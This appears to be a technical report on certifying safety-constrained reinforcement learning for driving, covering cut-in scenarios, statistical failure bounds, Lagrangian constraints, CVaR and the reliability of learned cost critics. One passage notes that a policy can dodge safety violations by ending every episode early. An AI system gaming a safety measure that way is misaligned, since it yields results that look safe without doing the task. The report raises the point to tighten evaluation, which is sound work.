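# Certifying safety-constrained reinforcement learning for driving against rare dangerous scenarios

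## What would it mean to certify a learned driving policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In automated driving, the surroundings are a road with other traffic, usually in a simulator. Training produces a policy, a learned function that turns what the vehicle observes into a driving action, such as a target speed or a change of position in the lane. This function is normally a neural network. No engineer wrote its rules, and nobody can tell from the network's numbers how the car will behave when something unusual happens in front of it. Anyone who wants to put the policy on a public road therefore needs other grounds for calling it safe.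 Supplying them is usually called certification.

Reward alone is a poor carrier of safety, since a policy can earn a good score by driving briskly and crashing now and then. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, set out the standard remedy, which is to keep a separate measure of harm, the cost. They add up reward R and cost C over a drive, shrinking later moments by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and take the average E over many drives with the policy π:

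J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ]  and  D(π) = E[Σ γᵗ Cₜ]

Safety-constrained reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the largest J among those whose D is at most η. In Li and Okhrin's own system, the cost combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. But η limits an average, and *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a policy under constraints and certifying it are different problems.

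### A car cuts in

In a motorway cut-in, a car from the next lane moves into the lane just ahead of the automated vehicle. Three numbers describe the cut-in well enough for most purposes: the gap between the two bumpers, how much faster the automated vehicle is travelling, and how hard the other car then brakes. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) replays a real case from recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo. The gap was 12 m when the other car began to change lanes, 7.6 m when it crossed the line and 5.0 m once it had merged, two and a half seconds after it started.

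Whether a policy copes depends on the three numbers together. Take invented but plausible values: a gap of 7.6 m, an automated vehicle travelling 3 m/s faster than the car ahead, and a policy that starts to brake after half a second and then slows at 6 m/s². With speed difference v, the other car's braking b, reaction time τ and own braking a (greater than b), the vehicle loses

vτ + ½bτ² + (v + bτ)² / 2(a − b)

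metres of gap before the two speeds match, provided neither car comes to a standstill first. If the other car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the loss is 3.75 m and the vehicle has 3.85 m to spare. At 4 m/s² the loss would be 8.25 m, which is more than the gap, and the cars collide. The border between the two outcomes lies at about 3.8 m/s².

A scenario is a short course of traffic events of this kind. Engineers call a scenario logical if its parameters are given as ranges ("a cut-in with a gap between 2 and 40 m") and concrete if every parameter has a single value, as in the calculation above. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. It determines which scenarios can occur, but not how often. The operational distribution is the frequency of each scenario in real driving within the ODD.

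### The failure probability per scenario

With these terms Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the quantity that a statistical safety claim is about. Write D for the space of all concrete scenarios in the ODD, Op(x) for the operational distribution, and I(x) for a function that equals 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability per scenario is

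θ = ∫_D I(x) Op(x) dx

θ is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from real driving. For the cut-in, x consists of the gap, speed difference and braking. The braking formula determines which values of x end in a collision, and the integral adds up the probability of those values in real traffic.

*Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) calculates a crash rate for cut-ins only, using two parameters, the distance between the cars and the rate at which it changes. It takes frequencies from records of ordinary driving and failures from simulation. To calculate θ, Zhao and colleagues split the ODD into logical scenarios and sum θᵢ·Opᵢ, the failure probability within each scenario times its share of all driving. If a policy failed in one cut-in out of a thousand, and cut-ins made up 2% of all scenarios, they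 would add 2 in 100,000 to θ.

The weights Op(x) are hard to obtain because they depend partly on the vehicle under test. Alhuraish and colleagues compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars with 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m for Waymo's cars and 9.57 m for human drivers. Gaps under 10 m made up 68.0% of the cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars, against 51.8% for human drivers, but gaps under 5 m were less common (9.1% against 14.4%). An assessor who used the distribution from human traffic would therefore underestimate how often Waymo's cars face gaps of 5 to 10 m and overestimate how often they face the more dangerous gaps under 5 m. The data are observational and come from a few American cities. The researchers acknowledge that Waymo's cars may leave more room ahead and that this may lead to the closer cut-ins, so a policy that drives differently could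 face a different operational distribution.

### What a quantitative claim has to contain

A safety claim has to be more specific than "the policy is 99.7% safe" before anyone can check it. An example could be that version 4.2 of the policy collides in at most 0.3% of cut-ins, drawn at random as they occur on motorways in its ODD, at 95% confidence. This claim has five parts, and changing any one of them changes what the number means.

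The system version comes first because further training turns a learned policy into a different function, with its own θ. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) ties its guarantee to the policy at one training step. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual statistical models for road testing assume a constant chance of failure, and that a software update can break that assumption.

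The assessor chooses what counts as a failure, which may be a fatality, any collision, a near miss, or a human taking over the wheel. In a constructed example from Zhao and colleagues, 500 scenarios on the road produce 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. The same drives could easily include no collisions, in which case an assessor who counted only collisions would report no failures. GS and colleagues describe a further problem specific to reinforcement learning: a policy can avoid all safety violations by ending every episode early. They therefore count an episode as failed if the policy broke the safety limit or did not complete its task.

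The scenario distribution defines what "at random" means. A policy's failure rate on cut-ins as Phoenix drivers perform them is a different quantity from its failure rate on cut-ins that a test engineer chose for their difficulty, and even a good policy may fail far more often on the engineer's cut-ins.

Readers often confuse the bound with the confidence level. The bound (0.3%) is an upper limit on the policy's failure probability, while the confidence level (95%) describes how reliable the procedure that produced the bound is. If assessors repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of the bounds they obtained would be correct. This does not mean that this particular policy has a 95% probability of being safe. A statement of that sort requires Bayesian methods, which start from a stated prior belief about θ and are only as reliable as that belief. GS and colleagues separately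 define the failure probability that the client is willing to accept, and they certify a policy only if the upper bound is at or below it. Testing cannot determine this acceptable level, because choosing it is a decision about tolerable risk.

### Proof, bound and approval

People use the word "certify" for three different achievements. One is a mathematical proof. The braking formula is a small example. For a gap of 7.6 m and a speed difference of 3 m/s, it proves that there will be no collision if the other car brakes at any rate up to 3.8 m/s², including rates that nobody tested. The proof assumes that the vehicle reacts within half a second and slows at 6 m/s², so it may not apply on a wet road. If the driving policy is a neural network, someone also has to prove that it always brakes as assumed. Methods for this exist, but they usually need access to the inside of the network. GS and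 colleagues regard proving the absence of errors as computationally intractable for a policy that the assessor can only query from outside.

A statistical bound needs no such access. The assessor runs the policy many times, counts the failures and calculates how large θ could still be. The bound applies to the distribution as a whole and allows for some failures within it, whereas a proof rules out failure throughout a set. Some methods combine the two. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* uses a barrier certificate, a tool from formal proof that separates safe states from unsafe ones, but its guarantee is statistical. With a stated confidence, the policy violates the safety constraints with less than a stated probability. In this report, "certificate" covers both proofs and statistical bounds.

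Approval by a regulator is a legal act. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), type-approval is the procedure by which an authority "certifies" that a type of vehicle or system meets the relevant requirements. In the United States, by contrast, the manufacturer or distributor certifies that a vehicle complies with the federal safety standards, and may not do so if reasonable care would have shown the certificate to be false or misleading, according to the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020). Neither definition requires a bound on θ. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted global rules for automated driving that require a manufacturer to show that its system poses "no unreasonable risk", as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. A mathematical certificate could be evidence for that, but it is neither necessary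 nor sufficient for approval.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose an assessor draws n scenarios independently from the operational distribution, runs the policy in each, and sees no failure. If the true failure probability is θ, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − θ)ⁿ. A policy with θ of ε or more therefore gets through with a chance of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To claim θ < ε at confidence 1 − δ, the assessor needs that chance to be no greater than δ:

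(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − ε) is never smaller than ε, one finds that

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

tests are always enough. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the requirement comes to about 3/ε. Statisticians in medicine know this as the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand: after no events in n cases, the interval from 0 to 3/n is a 95% confidence interval for the rate.

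One thousand clean runs thus bound the failure probability at 0.3%. A thousand is a realistic size for a research test. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) evaluates its driving agents on 1,000 validation scenarios to compare training methods. That number may be ample for the comparison, but it would be weak evidence of safety. If a car met ten scenarios an hour (an invented rate), a failure probability of 0.3% would mean one failure in about 33 hours of driving. Tightening the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number of tests by only about half.

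A bound can still be calculated when some runs fail, but it is looser. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for any sample size and finds the largest θ compatible with the observed number of failures at the chosen confidence level. With no failures, it reduces to the calculation above. One failure in 1,000 runs gives an upper bound of about 0.47%, and two give about 0.63%.

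All of this assumes that the draws are independent and the policy stays the same. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a fresh random state before every episode to keep the draws independent; a thousand slight variations on one recorded cut-in are nowhere near a thousand independent draws. A developer who finds a failure, retrains the policy and tests again has a new version, so the count of clean runs restarts from zero. The developer also can't keep retraining and testing until some version passes. A policy whose true failure probability is exactly 0.3% has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so among twenty such versions, one will pass by luck on average. The 95% confidence level applies only to a single test planned in advance. A count of zero failures is also only as reliable as the method used to detect them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide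 for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports "no events", and the same question applies to tests in a traffic simulator.

### Rare on the road and rare in training

Most driving is uneventful, so most scenarios in a random test of 1,000 will be too. A cut-in that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios has about a 1% chance of appearing in the test. How rare it is on the road depends on traffic and the operational design domain (ODD).

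*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) explains why the rarity of dangerous events in the training data hinders learning. Training estimates how to adjust the network by averaging over a batch of experience, but nearly all the information useful for safety is in the few critical moments, which include near misses as well as crashes. If these make up a fraction ρ of the data, then under a simplifying assumption the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate using only the critical moments. When ρ is one in a million, the paper's example, the noise overwhelms the signal. The policy may therefore have met the dangerous cut-in during training and still have learned almost nothing from it.

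Situations that are rare on the road are often rare in training too, because much training data comes from ordinary traffic, but training can be changed to include more of them. Li and Okhrin do this by replaying high-risk experiences more often. Situations that are common on the road can also be rare in training. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of work in the driving simulator CARLA, remarks that existing benchmark suites lack low-speed traffic, which any city driver meets daily. A random road test would soon expose a weakness in such situations, because they come up often.

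A cut-in at 5 m followed by hard braking on a wet motorway at night may well appear no more than a handful of times in either training or random testing. The policy then has little chance to learn to handle it, and the test has little chance of exposing that weakness. It is unclear what evidence could support a bound on failure in such a scenario.

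## What does a safety constraint in training limit?

Safety-constrained reinforcement learning limits harm by requiring that D(π) ≤ η. The training program runs episodes, each of which is one simulated drive from its start to the destination, a crash or a time limit. In the special case where every episode is a scenario drawn from the operational distribution, the cost is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not, and late costs count as much as early ones, D(π) equals θ, the failure probability per scenario. A policy that meets the limit then fails with a probability of at most η. In practice, developers define cost more broadly, simulators produce their own mix of traffic, and the training program has to estimate D(π) from the episodes it runs.

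### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the actions available in them, the reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities don't depend on anything before the current state. The constrained version, or CMDP, adds the cost and its limit, so that training maximises J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η.

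*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a CMDP for a car joining a busy motorway from a slip road. The state consists of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles relative to the car. The policy can steer left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on as before. The cost is the sum of three terms, for collisions, risky behaviour (including moving towards a lane that another vehicle occupies) and unexpected decisions. Because the cost combines these terms, two policies with the same D(π) may collide at quite different rates.

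Discounting also makes later collisions count less toward the limit. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets the discount factor γ to 0.99 per time step. A collision with a cost of 1 that happens 200 steps into a drive therefore adds 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, to the discounted sum. If all collisions came that late, a limit of 0.01 would allow them in more than 7% of drives.

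### A price that rises while the limit is broken

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian method introduces a number λ, the multiplier, which can't be negative, and looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

Training goes round a loop. The program runs the current policy in the simulator and records rewards and costs. From these it forms an estimate D̂ of the expected cost, often with a second neural network that learns to predict future cost. It then changes the multiplier, using a step size α:

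λ ← max(0, λ + α(D̂ − η))

With a limit of 0.01, an estimated cost of 0.06 and a step size of 1, λ rises by 0.05. Finally, the program adjusts the policy to increase J(π) − λD(π), and the loop repeats. The penalty for harm, λ, grows each round that the estimated cost is above the limit. When the estimate is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.

Suppose, as an invented example, that only two policies are available. The brisk one earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 0.03, the cautious one earns 8 at no cost, and the limit is 0.01. The brisk policy scores higher while the multiplier λ is below 2/0.03, or about 67. While the brisk policy runs, λ climbs past 67 and training switches to the cautious policy. Then λ falls and the brisk policy returns. Li and colleagues list such oscillation among the known weaknesses of the method. The best solution under the constraint is a mixture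 that uses the brisk policy on one drive in three, which gives an average cost of 0.01 and an average reward of about 8.7. A passenger on a brisk drive still faces an expected cost three times the limit, and the constraint permits this because it applies to the average over all drives.

### Averages, tails and single states

A limit on the average cost also limits how often large harms can occur. If the cost C of an episode is never negative and its average is at most η, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ c) ≤ η/c. With η at 0.01, a cost of 0.1 or more can occur in at most 10% of episodes, and a cost of 100 or more in at most one in 10,000.

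Two policies can use up these allowances in different ways. Policy A incurs a cost of 0.1 in 10% of its episodes, perhaps for passing too close to another car. Policy B incurs a cost of 100 in one episode in 10,000, for a serious crash. Neither incurs any cost in its other episodes. Both have a mean cost of 0.01 per episode, so they count as equally safe under an expected-cost limit.

Other constraints can separate them. A chance constraint, P(C > c₀) ≤ ε, bounds how often the cost exceeds a threshold c₀, regardless of how far it does so. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst share α of episodes (here α is a share, no longer a step size):

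CVaR_α(C) = min over v of { v + E[max(C − v, 0)] / α }

CVaR is the ordinary mean when α is 100%, and it concentrates on the worst outcomes as α shrinks. A limit at every state is stricter than any of these, because it forbids the policy from entering any state the designer has classed as unsafe, however well it drives otherwise.

| Measure | Policy A: frequent, small | Policy B: rare, severe |
|---|---|---|
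| Expected cost | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of any cost | 10% | 0.01% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of episodes | 0.1 | 1 |
| Highest cost in an episode | 0.1 | 100 |

A chance constraint that allows any cost in at most 1% of episodes would reject policy A and accept policy B, which is not what a safety engineer wants. Raising the threshold c₀ to 1 and lowering ε to one in 100,000 would accept A and reject B. CVaR, taken here as the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes, needs less tuning in this example. In 10,000 episodes with policy B, one of the worst 100 costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, so the average is 1. With policy A, all of the worst 1% cost 0.1. A CVaR limit of 0.5 would therefore reject only policy B. Li and colleagues suggest optimising CVaR as one way to reduce the collisions that remain with their method.

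All these figures assume that the true probabilities are known. If training runs policy B for 10,000 episodes, the chance that the crash never occurs is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimated mean and CVaR are then both zero, and policy B looks safer than policy A. The chance that the crash occurs at least twice is about 26%, and both estimates are then at least double their true values. By the 3/ε rule, a 95% chance of seeing the crash at least once requires about 30,000 episodes.

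The multiplier λ also depends on whether the sampled episodes happen to include a crash. Suppose each update of λ uses 100 episodes. With policy B, about 99 updates in 100 contain no crash, and each of these lowers λ slightly. An update that contains a crash raises λ by about 99 times as much. These changes cancel out over a very long run, but in a run of a few thousand episodes, every update may well lower λ. The penalty for harm then drifts towards zero even though the policy still crashes.

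Limits at every state avoid averaging across drives, but someone has to decide which states are unsafe, and training has to enforce that decision. Hu and colleagues use fixed rules on speed, time to collision and heading to define safe states, and require every stretch of five time steps to stay within them. They enforce this with a second multiplier and a network that learns to recognise unsafe stretches. The strict rule therefore enters training as another penalty, and its effectiveness depends on how accurately the network recognises those stretches. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, argue that fixed rules tie the constraint too closely to the scenarios used in training. In their example, a neighbouring car drives straight on in one scene and intends to turn in another. A rule that assigns cost from the measured state may treat the two scenes alike, although the second calls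 for a different response.

### Why rare crashes make training noisy

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains why trying to make up for a crash's rarity with a very large penalty causes problems. In its model, an overtaking manoeuvre without an accident earns a reward between −1 and 1. An accident earns −r and has probability p, so accidents lower the expected reward by pr. If pr is small compared with what bold driving gains, training will favour bold driving.

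Suppose a completed manoeuvre earns a reward of 1 and an abandoned one earns 0. A bold policy completes 95% of its manoeuvres and a careful policy 80%, but the bold policy has an accident once in a million attempts. Before any accident penalty, the bold policy earns an average of 0.15 more per attempt. A penalty of 1,000 per accident reduces that advantage by only 0.001, and the careful policy has the higher average reward only if the penalty exceeds 150,000. If the two policies differed by the whole reward range, the penalty r would have to be at least about 1/p, where p is the probability of an accident per attempt.

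Penalties of this size dominate the statistics. The average of the squared reward is at least pr², and the square of the average reward is at most (pr + 1 − p)². Subtracting one from the other gives

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

When p is small and r is at least 1/p, the variance is roughly pr², which is at least about 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a target of one accident in a billion manoeuvres, so the penalty has to be at least a billion. A penalty of a billion gives a variance of about a billion, or a standard deviation of about 32,000, on a scale where a perfect manoeuvre earns 1. Bringing the standard error of the average reward down to 1 would take about a billion episodes, and training requires the gradient of that average, which is even harder to estimate.

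A common way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, before calculating the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only shifts the difficulty to estimating the baseline, which is just as hard. They add that the program has to run about 1/p episodes on average before it sees an accident. That is true if the simulator produces accidents at their natural rate, but a developer can also start episodes in dangerous situations. They propose moving hard safety rules from the learned part of the system to a conventional trajectory planner.

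The same argument applies to a constraint in training. If each collision counts as 1, λ takes the place of r. In the overtaking example, λ must exceed 150,000 for the careful policy to score higher, and the collision term then contributes a variance of about λ²p, or 22,500. The algorithm sets λ automatically, but λ must still be as large as r, so the estimates are just as noisy.

Liu and Feng derive a similar factor in a different way. Their "curse of rarity" factor is 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of critical moments in the data. Their theorem requires that ordinary moments contribute nothing to the gradient on average. It also requires that the squared size of a single contribution does not depend on whether the moment was critical, which they expect to be roughly true at the start of training, when the network's weights are random. Under these conditions, most of the noise in the gradient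 comes from uneventful driving, so leaving out uneventful moments helps. But with the enormous penalties in the overtaking model, nearly all the noise comes from accidents, and leaving out uneventful episodes would hardly reduce it. To reduce it, the program would have to encounter dangerous events more often.

Liu and Feng also observe that the problem gets worse as a policy becomes safer, because the policy gets into fewer critical situations and the training data then contain less information about the failures that remain.

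### What driving trials have measured

The published trials are much too small to measure such rare failures, but they show what constraints achieve at higher failure rates. Hu and colleagues used MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles random road maps from curves, junctions, roundabouts and ramps. They trained on 20 maps and tested each method in 200 drives on 20 other maps. Every collision or departure from the lane added 1 to the cost. They report the average cost per drive rather than a collision rate, and their table of training settings omits the cost limit.

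Without a constraint, the standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) reached the destination in 71% of drives, at an average cost of 15.25. A Lagrangian version of PPO, which limits expected cost, reduced the cost to 2.56 but arrived in only 63% of drives. The Lagrangian version of TRPO, a related algorithm, had a cost of 1.57 and arrived in 27%. Hu and colleagues' own method, which adds the limit on five-step stretches, arrived in 91% at a cost of 1.31. Its cost was only 0.26 lower than Lagrangian TRPO's, a small difference given that each method's results varied by about 1 between groups of test drives. Even the best method averaged more than one collision or lane departure per drive.

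Li and colleagues come closer to measuring safety because they report collision rates. They trained policies in medium-density traffic in the simulator highway-env, then tested each policy in 400 merges at each of three traffic densities. They started with SACD, a version of the soft actor-critic algorithm for a fixed set of actions, and first added a Lagrangian cost limit. The full method also replaces unsafe actions at run time and changes how the networks learn to predict future reward and cost. For comparison, they tested two other learning algorithms, PPO and Dueling DQN, and a conventional planner that searches a lattice of possible paths.

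| Method | Collision rate in dense / medium / light traffic | Average cost in dense / medium / light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SACD, no constraint | 1.0% / 0.8% / 0.5% | 0.44 / 0.25 / 0.10 |
| SACD with cost limit | 0.3% / 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.23 / 0.13 / 0.04 |
| Full method | 0.3% / 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 |
| PPO, no constraint | 0.3% / 1.8% / 0.8% | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.01 |
| Dueling DQN, no constraint | 1.3% / 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.50 / 0.28 / 0.08 |
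| Lattice planner | 1.2% / 1.0% / 2.7% | not given |

The cost limit roughly halved the average cost of SACD, but its effect on collisions is much less certain. In dense traffic, collisions fell from about four in 400 merges to about one. If the two policies were equally safe, five collisions would still split at least this unevenly about 38% of the time. At 95% confidence, one collision in 400 merges is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, and two collisions with a rate of up to about 1.6%. In medium traffic, moving from the cost limit alone to the full method cut the cost about sixfold, from 0.13 to 0.02, but did not change the measured collision rate.

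Training lasted half a million steps. At two decisions per second and about 12 seconds per merge, that is at most about 20,000 merges. A failure that happens once in 100,000 merges would have about an 82% chance of never occurring during training.

### Constraints or hand-tuned penalties?

The alternative to a constraint is to include a fixed penalty for collisions in the reward. In an early example, *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) varied the collision penalty of a baseline policy between −1 and −5, and the penalty for each action between −0.05 and 0, to trace the trade-off between safety and speed at an intersection. Each setting gives one policy, and the developer finds out how often it collides only after training it. The effect of a penalty also depends on the rest of the reward function, so a penalty of −3 may produce a different collision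 rate if the reward for arriving quickly changes.

A cost limit is stated in units of harm, and the developer can set it before training begins. Li and colleagues tried limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. The average cost depended strongly on the limit, but the average reward changed only slightly, so they could adjust safety without redesigning the reward. The largest limit made the results unstable, the smallest slowed training, and 0.01 worked best. They also let the limit vary with traffic density and how much risk the user accepts. An assessor would then want to know which setting the claimed failure rate refers to.

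These are good engineering reasons to prefer constraints, but they are weaker as arguments about safety, because in any single round the Lagrangian method trains on a reward with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. Hu and colleagues compare a limit on expected cost to reshaping the reward, and say this is why the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO had lower arrival rates. A constraint also does not always beat a penalty. In Li and colleagues' trial, unconstrained PPO had the same collision rate in dense traffic as the full method, and a lower average cost in both dense and light traffic, although it did worse in medium traffic and learned more slowly.

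### What the convergence theorems assume

Li and colleagues prove that their multiplier λ converges to nearly the right value. They assume that the policy in each round falls short of the best possible policy for the current λ by less than ε. The final multiplier is then at most χ√(ε/μ) away from an ideal one, where χ and μ are constants.

This assumption is hard to meet with a deep network. For a task with a small table of states, a program can calculate the best policy for a given λ almost exactly. Training a deep network instead takes a few gradient steps on a function with many local optima, using a learned estimate of cost, and nobody can calculate how far the resulting policy is from the best one. So ε and the bound are both unknown. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of iterations and the replacement of unsafe actions. Error also arises when the sampled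 episodes miss a rare crash.

Even an exact multiplier does not guarantee that training ends on a policy within the permitted cost. In the example with two policies, the brisk and the cautious policy score equally well at the ideal value of λ, which is about 67. Training could therefore end on the brisk policy, at three times the permitted cost, even with ε equal to zero. Some theorems bound the violation directly. Rong and colleagues cite an algorithm by Mondal and others that keeps both the shortfall in reward and the excess cost within a chosen margin, for policies of a general form. But if the tolerable crash rate is one in a million, the margin has to be smaller than that, and the number of samples needed grows as the margin shrinks.

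Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the Markov assumption holds in traffic, because what other road users do next may depend on more than the current state. If the state contains only positions and speeds, a driver who has been edging towards the lane marking for several seconds looks the same as one who has just arrived there, though the first is more likely to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that basic policy-gradient training works without the assumption, but methods that learn to predict future cost from the current state, such as Li and colleagues', generally rely on it.

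Even if all its assumptions held, a theorem would limit the average cost only in the traffic used for training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn that constraints on expected cost can still permit violations, especially early in training or when conditions differ from those in training. The merging trial is consistent with this warning. SACD with a cost limit but no run-time correction averaged a cost of 0.13 in the medium traffic it had trained in, and the same policy averaged 0.23 in dense traffic. Both averages exceed 0.1, the largest cost limit that Li and colleagues consider, though the reported averages may not discount later costs as the constraint does.

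## Can the policy's own risk estimates be trusted in situations training rarely saw?

The estimated cost D̂, which is used to adjust the multiplier λ, often comes from a second neural network, the cost critic. For any state and action, the critic predicts how much harm will follow. It is least reliable in dangerous situations that training rarely produced, and its output doesn't show how many training examples support it. This limits its use on the road as a warning that the car is in danger.

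### How a cost critic learns

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, a study of constrained reinforcement learning with corrupted sensor readings, give the usual definition. If the car is in state s and takes action a, the critic should predict the average discounted cost from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

The training program could estimate this by driving to the end of the episode and adding up the costs. Most critics learn from single time steps instead. The program observes the immediate cost c, the next state s′ and the next action a′, and calculates a target:

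y = c + γ Q(s′, a′)

It then adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between y and Q(s, a). Only c is observed, and the rest of the target y is the critic's own prediction for a moment later. Using the critic's predictions to train it in this way is called bootstrapping.

Suppose that a cut-in has three steps: the other car edges towards the lane marking, crosses it, and brakes. In this example, the automated vehicle always hits it after the third step, and the collision has a cost of 1. With γ at 0.99, the correct predictions for the three steps are 0.98, 0.99 and 1. All predictions start at zero, and each update moves a prediction a tenth of the way to its target, with the steps updated in time order. The first crash changes only the prediction for the braking step. After three crashes, the critic predicts 0.27 for the braking, 0.028 for the crossing and 0.001 for the edging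 over, when a warning would be most useful.

Programs usually store experiences and replay them many times, so information about a crash reaches the estimates for earlier moments faster than this. But replay can't show whether the stored cases were typical. Suppose a close cut-in with hard braking ends in a collision 20% of the time, and training contained three of them. There is a 51% chance that none of the three ended in a collision, in which case a critic that fits its data perfectly would predict a collision risk of zero. If one of the three did, it would predict about a third.

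Training also does little to correct a neural network's errors in rare states. The training loss is the squared error averaged over the sampled states, so an error of 0.2 in a state that makes up one in 100,000 samples adds 0.2² × 10⁻⁵, or 4 × 10⁻⁷. An error of 0.001 in every state adds 10⁻⁶, more than twice as much. Training will therefore reduce tiny errors elsewhere even if that makes the network less accurate in the rare state. Its prediction there depends mostly on similar-looking states, nearly all of them harmless.

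Xu and colleagues train a pessimistic critic. They consider every action the policy might take if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, and base the critic's training target on the action with the highest predicted cost. (Their printed training loss uses the lowest predicted cost, which is the most favourable case, but this is presumably a slip.) This method guards against disturbed readings in states visited during training, but it adds no information about a cut-in that never occurred there.

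### Random traffic and missing data

A prediction of harm can be uncertain for two reasons. In a cut-in, the other driver may or may not brake hard, and no amount of data will settle which happens this time. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The critic may also have seen too few such cut-ins to estimate how often they end badly. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. A car can leave more room for a driver who might brake, but how much more is a guess if the critic lacks data.

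An ensemble tries to measure the missing knowledge. It is a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Suppose that five critics predict collision probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35% for one cut-in, an average of 20%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), and across the ensemble it splits into two parts:

mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ = 0.147 + 0.013 = 0.16

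Of the total variance of 0.16, 0.147 comes from randomness in traffic and 0.013 from disagreement between the five critics. If all five had predicted a 20% risk, the total would still be 0.16, but all of it would come from randomness in traffic.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, use this split in a system named GTR2L. Each network in their ensemble predicts the next state and its cost, along with a variance. They take the predicted variance as traffic randomness, the spread between the networks as missing knowledge, and combine the two into one uncertainty σ̂. With the predicted cost ĉ and σ̂ both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the risk is

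f = 0.9ĉ + 0.1σ̂

and training keeps the average of f below 0.5. If the networks know nothing about a situation and predict no cost, f is only 0.1. Ignorance alone can therefore never bring the estimate near the limit. GTR2L does also use σ̂ to widen safety margins and to shorten the stretch of future that it simulates. In four simulated urban settings, its policies collided in 4% of drives on average, against 10% for soft actor-critic with a Lagrangian cost limit and 12% without one. That is a comparison of whole systems, and it leaves open whether σ̂ was high in the right places.

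A distributional critic learns the probability of each possible future cost rather than only the average. Where an ordinary critic outputs 0.2, a distributional one might output an 80% chance of no cost and a 20% chance of a collision, from which a developer can calculate the CVaR. This distribution describes the randomness in the data the critic has seen, so it would be a spike at zero after three harmless cut-ins, just as it would be after three million.

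Ensembles have a related weakness because their members are so similar. In GTR2L, the five networks differ in their random initialisation and the random batches they train on. If all the recorded cut-ins of some kind ended harmlessly, every resampling of them is harmless too, and the networks may all predict zero. Missing inputs can cause the same problem. If the state contains positions and speeds but not how wet the road is, a cut-in in the rain looks exactly like thousands of cut-ins on dry roads, and the networks will agree on the wrong answer. Ensembles tend to disagree when a situation looks unlike the training data, so they are much less useful when it looks familiar but turns out differently.

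### Testing the estimates on rare states

A risk estimate is calibrated if, among all the states to which it assigns a 10% chance of collision, about 10% lead to one, and likewise for other probabilities. An estimate can be well calibrated across all driving but very badly calibrated in a few rare states. Suppose a critic predicts a 0.1% risk everywhere, which is correct in 100,000 ordinary states, but the true risk in ten rare states is 20%. It predicts about 100 collisions in total when the expected number is 102, so it looks well calibrated overall even though it underestimates the risk in the rare states by a factor of 200.

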